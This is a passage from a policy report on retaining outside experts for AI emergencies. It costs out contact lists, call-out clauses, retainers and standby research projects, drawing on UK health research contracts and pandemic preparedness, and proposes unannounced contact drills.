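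The table gives rough estimates for a group of 20, assuming that a day of a researcher's time costs £800 including overheads.

| Option | What the institute gains | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contact list, with skills and conflicts recorded | It knows whom to phone first | £5,000 a year |
| Advance release | Employers have already agreed in principle | £5,000 to set up |
| Optional call-out clause with pay | Terms are settled for anyone who says yes | Legal drafting, then £16,000 for each day that all 20 work |
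| Retainer | Named people have set aside time | £120,000 a year |
| Research project approved in advance | A particular test or study is ready to run | £50,000–£200,000 a project, plus upkeep |

### A contact list and a letter from the employer

A useful list would describe people by the tasks they could do. The label "machine learning" fits almost everybody in the three networks, so an official deciding whom to phone first would need a description that fits very few, such as "can reproduce a failure in a language model overnight". Each entry should also give a phone number the person answers at weekends, a deputy, the models the person already has accounts for, any security clearance, and every AI developer that employs or funds them.

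People would have to consent to the institute keeping these details. They could also consent to the other two institutes seeing them, which would quickly show that the British and Canadian institutes were both counting on Yoshua Bengio. Asking for consent is also a mild test of willingness, since someone who ignores three emails in a quiet month probably won't respond in an emergency.

British universities should find the question about conflicts easy to answer. Under clause 10.2 of the Alignment Project's terms, the AI Security Institute already expects grantees to have procedures for managing "any actual or perceived bias or conflicts of interest", so it would only need to ask for the results.

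The employer's letter could be one paragraph long. It would name the expert, the deputy and whoever would take over the expert's teaching, and allow up to ten working days of emergency work a year at a day's notice. Somebody with the authority to bind the employer would sign it. A university could still change its mind during an emergency, but it would at least have considered releasing the expert beforehand, and the institute would know whom to call. Members of the US consortium could add the same people to their agreements at the same time.

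### The health department's emergency clause

The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) manages research funding for England's health department. NIHR's *Research Contract* with University College London, signed in May 2023, pays for a professor's work on newborn survival in poor countries. Clause 3.12 is very close to a call-out duty. In a public health emergency, it lets the department "direct the Contractor to suspend or cease any part of its current activity" and to do emergency work instead.

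The trigger is a decision by England's Chief Medical Officer that urgent public health research is necessary, taking account of the World Health Organization's list of health emergencies. This seems a good design because one named person decides, and the outside list makes it harder to treat ordinary busy periods as emergencies. There is no equally established list of AI emergencies, so an AI clause would have to rely more on the named person's judgement.

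The clause also requires the university to ensure that everyone working on the project is contractually obliged to follow its terms, including any changes to them. AISI's clause 2.4 lets the government change the project, but the researchers have made no such commitment.

In other ways the duty is too strong to copy. Emergency work means "any work specified by the Authority" that directly relates to the response, so the department could ask a specialist in newborn care to do something she has never done. The department must take account of patients in her study and of commitments that can't wait. But clause 3.12 sets no notice period or maximum number of days, and it gives her no right to refuse.

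Funding is also a problem. The department's payments in any year cannot exceed the agreed budget, except to adjust for inflation, so emergency work would use up money meant for newborn research. The first page of the contract mentions emergency work "in addition to" the research, but clause 3.12 covers only work that replaces the research. A university's lawyers might reasonably ask who would pay for additional work.

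The NIHR contract for a professor at the University of Bristol gives the department the same power. The London contract follows a standard form, so the duty probably covers many other researchers. There seems to be no public record of the department using this power. The two contracts are good evidence that leading universities will agree to a call-out duty, but they don't show how many researchers would turn up.

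### Paying to keep people available

The UK's Health Protection Research Units take a gentler approach. They are partnerships between universities and the UK Health Security Agency, which protects the public from infectious diseases and other hazards. In an earlier call for applications, reposted by the VALIDATE Network, NIHR wanted the units to "provide a flexible staff capacity in the event of a major health protection incident". HPRU EZI's *NIHR begins applications process for HPRU 2025-2030* (2023), a notice from the Liverpool unit that studies emerging infections, lists an immediate response to emerging priorities as part of the 2025–30 round's purpose.

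The government is spending £80 million on the current round of units, of which the University of Bristol received £5.5 million, or about £1.1 million a year. Another £5.3 million pays for a network to coordinate the 13 units until 2030, according to HPRU EZI's *New network to provide national leadership for health protection research* (2026). Most of this money buys research that the government wants anyway, though the units would be expensive if their only purpose were to help in emergencies. The emergency capacity is a by-product, and it comes with years of joint work between the academics and the agency's staff.

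Liverpool offers an example of how such a unit helps. The World Health Organization declared mpox an international emergency in August 2024. By October, The Pandemic Institute's *Emerging Threats Funding Call* (2024) was offering money for research on the new variant, but only to the institute's own investigators and those of the Liverpool unit. Limiting the call to people the funders already knew presumably saved a good deal of time. But about two months had passed and the researchers still had to apply, so such a unit would be more useful for an AI institute's month-long investigation than for the first week of an emergency.

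The American equivalent for modelling is Insight Net, a network run by the CDC's forecasting centre. In 2023 the CDC announced $262.5 million over five years for 13 lead partners, or about $4 million a year each. It makes the awards as cooperative agreements, a type of federal funding in which the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. The partners build and test modelling tools with health departments in ordinary times, so officials should already know the partners when an outbreak begins. There is little public evidence on how fast the partners respond, and the network is too young to have faced anything like COVID-19. NIST could still use cooperative agreements because, unlike CRADAs, they would let it pay outside organisations.

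The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is closer to a true retainer. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency contracts with private security firms in advance, with a budget of €36 million over three years. A national authority facing a serious cyber incident can ask for their help and should get an answer within 48 hours. The agency can convert any time not needed for incidents into preparation, such as testing an organisation's defences. It is too early to judge how well the reserve performs, but converting unused time is a good idea for AI. A government that has paid for five days of a tester's time could use any days left at the end of the financial year for its ordinary testing.

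UKHSA has bought laboratory capacity in a similar way. BidSonar's supplier profile, *Randox Clinical Laboratory Services Ltd*, describes a contract with a "Cold State" for normal times and a "Hot State" for emergencies, when the company must be able to run at least 100,000 tests a day. UKHSA's *Surge Laboratory Capacity in the event of a Health Emergency* (2026) gives the total value as £331 million. Testing an AI model would cost far less, but a contract with two states could work equally well for a firm that tests models. UKHSA (2026) began consulting possible suppliers in January and announced the award in August, so an institute that wants a retainer needs to start well before it expects an emergency.

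### Studies that waited eight years for a pandemic

The most thoroughly tested model is a research project that a funder approves in advance and holds until needed. It came out of the 2009 influenza pandemic, when British funders commissioned studies quickly but some still finished too late to affect patients' care. Elsewhere, one trial of steroids for critically ill patients began two or three weeks after the peak and recruited 26 of the 438 people it needed (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017, *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation*).

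In 2011 NIHR invited researchers to prepare studies for the next pandemic. Each team would set up its study, obtain ethical and regulatory approval, and then wait with "only minimal maintenance funding until research starts". NIHR would decide when to start, in discussion with the researchers, and would release the full budget only then. Teams had to show that they could begin at short notice and report within months. NIHR expected them to wait for up to three years, but most waited about eight.

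*The United Kingdom hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that eight of the nine studies started work on COVID-19. One of the eight, a study of hospital patients, is missing from the same group's list of standby studies a year earlier and had money from another funder. Without it, seven of eight started, which is still excellent. This rate isn't comparable with the NHS's 5% or the estimates for the AI networks, because each study needed only one keen team to restart it, and NIHR had chosen those teams for their ability to do so.

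Some of the studies were useful quickly. By the end of March 2020 the hospital study had enrolled over 3,250 patients and was sending results to SPI-M and SAGE. A Cambridge model of influenza was already helping SPI-M in February. A trial of the steroid dexamethasone became part of RECOVERY, a much larger trial of COVID-19 treatments. RECOVERY recruited its first patient within two weeks of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic, and later found that dexamethasone saved lives. It might have tested the drug without the earlier trial, but the standby team had spent years working out how to do so in a crowded hospital.

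The people who ran the studies also wrote this account, and they used "activated" loosely. For example, they counted a Scottish study of vaccines and treatments as activated while its COVID-19 version was still waiting for ethical and privacy permissions.

The portfolio might also have been unsuited to COVID-19, because NIHR had asked for studies of influenza. Fortunately, the teams had been asked in 2018 to adapt their work to other new infections. An AI institute that prepared only for models that help make a pathogen could be similarly unprepared for a model that misled doctors. It would be safer to prepare work that almost any emergency would need, such as a method for checking whether a developer's fix has removed a behaviour.

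The one study that never started was going to collect blood samples through the Health Survey for England, which cancelled its home visits because of social distancing. Simpson, Beever and colleagues (2019), in *The UK’s pandemic influenza research portfolio*, had pointed out this dependence the year before. The AI equivalent would be a test that runs only through a developer's public service. If the developer switched the model off, the test would stop working when the government needed it, so the team should arrange another way to access the model beforehand.

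Several teams kept their studies in working order by using them. One ran its study at between five and 20 GP practices every winter. Another studied Zika with its system for tracking illness in pregnancy. Imperial College London's *Ready to respond when it matters most* describes a newer example, a household study that a research unit is piloting and could use to track how an infection spreads early in an outbreak. An AI team could likewise run its standby test on each important new model, which would give the institute useful results every few months and show whether the test still worked.

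A standby project also needs somebody to decide when to end it. According to the Nottingham Clinical Trials Unit, NIHR closed the original steroid trial in April 2022 because RECOVERY could by then test the same drug against influenza. AI tests will probably go out of date much faster, so it seems sensible to decide each year whether to renew them.

### A draft call-out term

The terms below borrow the named decision-maker from the health department's contract but let people refuse. The numbers are suggestions.

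| Item | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The institute's director states in writing that an AI system is causing serious harm, or may soon do so, and that the institute needs outside help. The statement lapses after 30 days unless the director renews it. |
| Notice | The expert answers yes or no within 12 hours. An expert who says yes starts within 48 hours of the call. |
| Maximum | Ten working days in any 12 months, unless the expert and the employer agree to more. |
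| Pay | The government pays the employer £800 a day, and the funder extends the expert's existing project by the time lost. |
| Liability | The government makes no claim against the expert or the employer for honest mistakes. As far as the law allows, it also covers claims by other people. |
| Confidentiality | The expert keeps marked material secret. Before work starts, both sides agree on what the expert may say if some of it leaks. |
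| Publication | The expert may publish after 90 days. The government may remove only details that would help somebody cause harm. |
| Refusal | The expert may refuse without giving a reason. Refusing has no effect on grants or membership. |

Members and grantees only have to answer the call, and they can decline. A quick "no" is still valuable on the first day of an emergency because the official can move on to the next name. Forcing a reluctant researcher to examine a failing model would probably produce poor work.

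In the US consortium, NIST could add the term in its next round of amendments. The amendment would say that assessing a failing model counts as part of the research plan, and would make an exception to the ban on national security testing if that ban still exists. Pay would have to come from a separate contract or cooperative agreement, which both sides should sign before any emergency. Liability is harder to resolve because, although NIST could perhaps suspend the indemnity that members give it, US law generally stops federal agencies from making open-ended promises to cover other people's losses. A cautious member might therefore want insurance, which somebody would have to pay for.

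For a CIFAR award, the Canadian institute's director would send the statement to CIFAR, and one of the programme's directors would call the researchers. This keeps the government at a distance from the people it funds. The award would treat call-out days as project work, so that CIFAR could pay salaries for them, and would lift the 20% limit on computing costs for those days. CIFAR is a charity and probably couldn't take on the legal risk of a wrong answer about a hospital's AI system, so the federal government would have to take it on. CIFAR should also get written confirmation from the department that it may spend its C$27 million on call-outs.

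The UK term would be the shortest, because the grant agreement already covers changes to the work, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. DSIT would mainly need to add the right to refuse, a limit on days and an exception to the indemnity. It should also replace "reasonable" notice with a number. The UK government's *Model Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), a template for all departments, leaves blank the number of days' notice a department must give before changing a project. DSIT could enter one working day for call-outs and 30 for everything else.

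Many of the British and Canadian projects are short, so the call-out term would be better in a separate letter that lasts for two years after the research finishes. The institute could then keep good people on its reserve without funding another project for each of them.

### Twenty people for five days a year

Suppose AISI retained 20 researchers, and paid for five days of each person's time every year whether or not there was an emergency.

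| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paid days | 20 people × 5 days × £800 | £80,000 |
| Fee for staying reachable | 20 people × £1,000 | £20,000 |
| Administration and drills | A quarter of a post that costs £80,000 | £20,000 |
| Total | | £120,000 |

The day rate affects the total most. The total would fall to £90,000 if all 20 were postdocs at £500 a day, and rise to £190,000 if they were commercial testers at £1,500. These figures exclude computing, which could add a lot if the team had to run thousands of tests on a big model.

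The researchers would spend one of the five days on training and a drill and keep the other four for an emergency. If none had happened by the last quarter of the year, they could spend those days testing new models with AISI's staff, much as the EU reserve converts its unused time. They would then know the institute's software and the people who run it. Calling on all 20 researchers for the full ten days in an emergency would cost another £80,000 if they had used none of their paid days, or up to £160,000 if they had used them all. In the second case, they would also exceed the yearly maximum, so AISI would need everyone's agreement.

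If 60% of the group started within a week, AISI would have 12 people, compared with the four or five that all three networks together might supply. The 60% is a guess, but these people would have volunteered, their employers would have agreed, and they would already have working accounts. Over five years the scheme would cost £600,000, or £50,000 for each person who came if there was one emergency in that time. But £400,000 of that would have paid for ordinary days of work, so the standby itself would cost about £17,000 a person.

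The institute could instead spend the £120,000 on one more member of staff, who would work about 220 days a year, compared with 100 from the reserve, and could start within the hour. This is clearly better for routine testing. The reserve makes more sense if the institute can't predict which skills it will need, because 20 people can include a hospital computing specialist, a statistician and somebody who understands power grids. The case for the reserve is probably strongest in the United States, where 20 people would be a large addition to the centre's small staff.

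The most expensive option is for a government to employ a standing team. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which leads the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team with UKHSA, says the team had £20 million over five years. That is £4 million a year, or 33 times the cost of the retainer, for people whose main job is responding to outbreaks. Few governments would pay this much for a team to handle AI emergencies until they had seen several.

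### Objections to a duty

Some researchers might not apply for a grant that came with a call-out duty. A professor in another country, for example, might be wary of promising to help the British government. Such a duty probably doesn't put everyone off, since two strong universities accepted a much harsher one in their contracts with the health department. But the department is a major funder of medical research in England, so universities can't easily refuse its terms, whereas AI researchers have plenty of other offers. The safest approach is to make the term optional and choose grant winners before asking who wants to accept it. If almost nobody does, the institute will have learned, with little effort, that few of its grantees are willing to commit to helping in an emergency.

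A second worry is that a duty would compromise academic independence. A researcher on a government retainer may find it harder to say publicly that the government was wrong to leave a model running. The right to refuse helps, and so does paying the university rather than the researcher. The right to publish matters most, but the 90-day delay in the draft weakens it. An expert who thought the public was in danger would have to stay silent for three months or break the agreement. The agreement could let an independent scientist shorten the delay, though this would add another person to find quickly in an emergency. Researchers who dislike these terms could stay on the contact list and advise when they chose to.

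The money might also come out of research, though the direct cost is small: a £120,000 retainer is less than 0.5% of the £27 million that the Alignment Project has awarded. The researchers' time is a bigger concern, because the people most worth calling are often doing the most valuable work. NIHR faced a similar problem in the second wave of COVID-19. It advised that clinical research staff it funded should move to front-line duties only in exceptional circumstances, according to Bournemouth University's *Department of Health and Social Care statement on prioritisation of research studies* (2021), and the department expected redeployed staff to return afterwards. A yearly limit of ten days and a trigger that expires after 30 would protect AI research in much the same way. These limits would not help if directors declared emergencies too readily, so an institute should publish each trigger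 statement once it is safe.

The hardest objection to answer is that a reserve would favour people with company ties. Someone who already has access to a developer's internal models can start sooner than someone who doesn't, and a company can release staff more easily than a university can in the middle of term. An institute that chose only for speed would fill its reserve with people it could not trust to judge a repair. It could set a limit, for example that no developer may employ or fund more than five of the 20 members. At least 15 people would then be free to judge any one company's model, although some of them might work for its competitors. The limit seems worth setting even though it would probably exclude a few excellent testers.

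On balance, it is worth requiring members and grantees to reply to an emergency request, but not to work on it. Requiring them to work would bring in few extra people in the first week, because a university that didn't want to help could spend longer than that arguing about the wording of the requirement.

### An unannounced contact test

All of these arrangements could seem sound and still fail in an emergency. The AI tabletop exercises held so far have mostly been practice in sharing information, so an institute would learn more from calling its experts without warning and counting how many come.

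AISI could run such a test on a morning known only to two members of staff. They would send a text and an email to the whole reserve and to 50 of AISI's other grantees, picked at random. Each message should begin with the word "exercise", so that nobody thinks the emergency is real and cancels a lecture or phones a journalist. The message would describe an imaginary failure and ask people to go through the same stages as in a real call-out.

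| Stage | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | A reply from the person; automatic replies don't count | 12 hours |
| Available | The person could start in time and has no conflict that rules them out | 12 hours |
| Released | The employer confirms in writing | 24 hours |
| Started | The person logs in and finishes a half-hour task on a public model | 48 hours |

The institute should divide each result by the number of people it contacted. If 30 of the 50 grantees acknowledged the message and five finished the task, the yield after two days would be 10%. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, but that is still much better than guessing. The institute could also compare the stages to see what to fix. If 20 people were available and only six had their employers' consent, the institute should spend its time on release letters rather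 than on finding more experts.

For many years, health agencies have run call-down drills, in which they contact their emergency staff and time the replies. The CDC's preparedness programme has used a target of 60 minutes for staff in leading roles to report for duty. Academics need longer because, unlike those staff, they are not employees with an emergency role, but an institute could reasonably hold its own duty officers to the 60-minute target.

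The best evidence on what a drill finds comes from the dexamethasone trial. In September 2015, Lim and colleagues pretended that a pandemic had begun and activated the trial at one hospital. Replies were prompt, and once a volunteer playing a patient had arrived, staff needed only 23 minutes to enrol the volunteer and dispense the dummy drug. But the team found incorrect contact details and outdated documents. The drug's quality check was late because the only person qualified to do it was away without cover. The pharmacy's stock system would also have required staff to open the boxes in a way that could have spoiled the experiment.

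The drug reached the hospital on day 28, the trial's deadline for recruiting its first patient, and the volunteer arrived two days later as arranged. Lim and colleagues count this as a success, which is slightly generous. They had also agreed the timing with the hospital beforehand, so a real emergency would have been harder. But the exercise cost only £1,995, about half of it for one-off preparation, and it led the team to appoint two deputies for the chief investigator. A similar exercise would be an inexpensive way for an AI institute to discover that its only expert on a particular model is unavailable.

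Two drills a year, one of them at a weekend, would probably be enough. More might annoy people into leaving. Somebody should also check the list between drills. *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar check, in which the steroid trial's managers reviewed each hospital's readiness and interest in detail every year.

Bounced emails are the most obvious sign that a list of experts is out of date. Other signs are deputies who have left, conflict-of-interest records that nobody has updated since a researcher took a company's money, and experts who haven't worked with the institute for a year. Simpson and colleagues describe a standby study built on a patient record system that GPs were gradually abandoning, and an AI test written for last year's models could easily become obsolete too. They also report that hospital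 administrators regularly tried to close the standby studies because they had never come across research that was supposed to be inactive. If a university's contracts office asks whether it can close a call-out agreement, the institute should phone the researcher that day to check that she still expects to be called.
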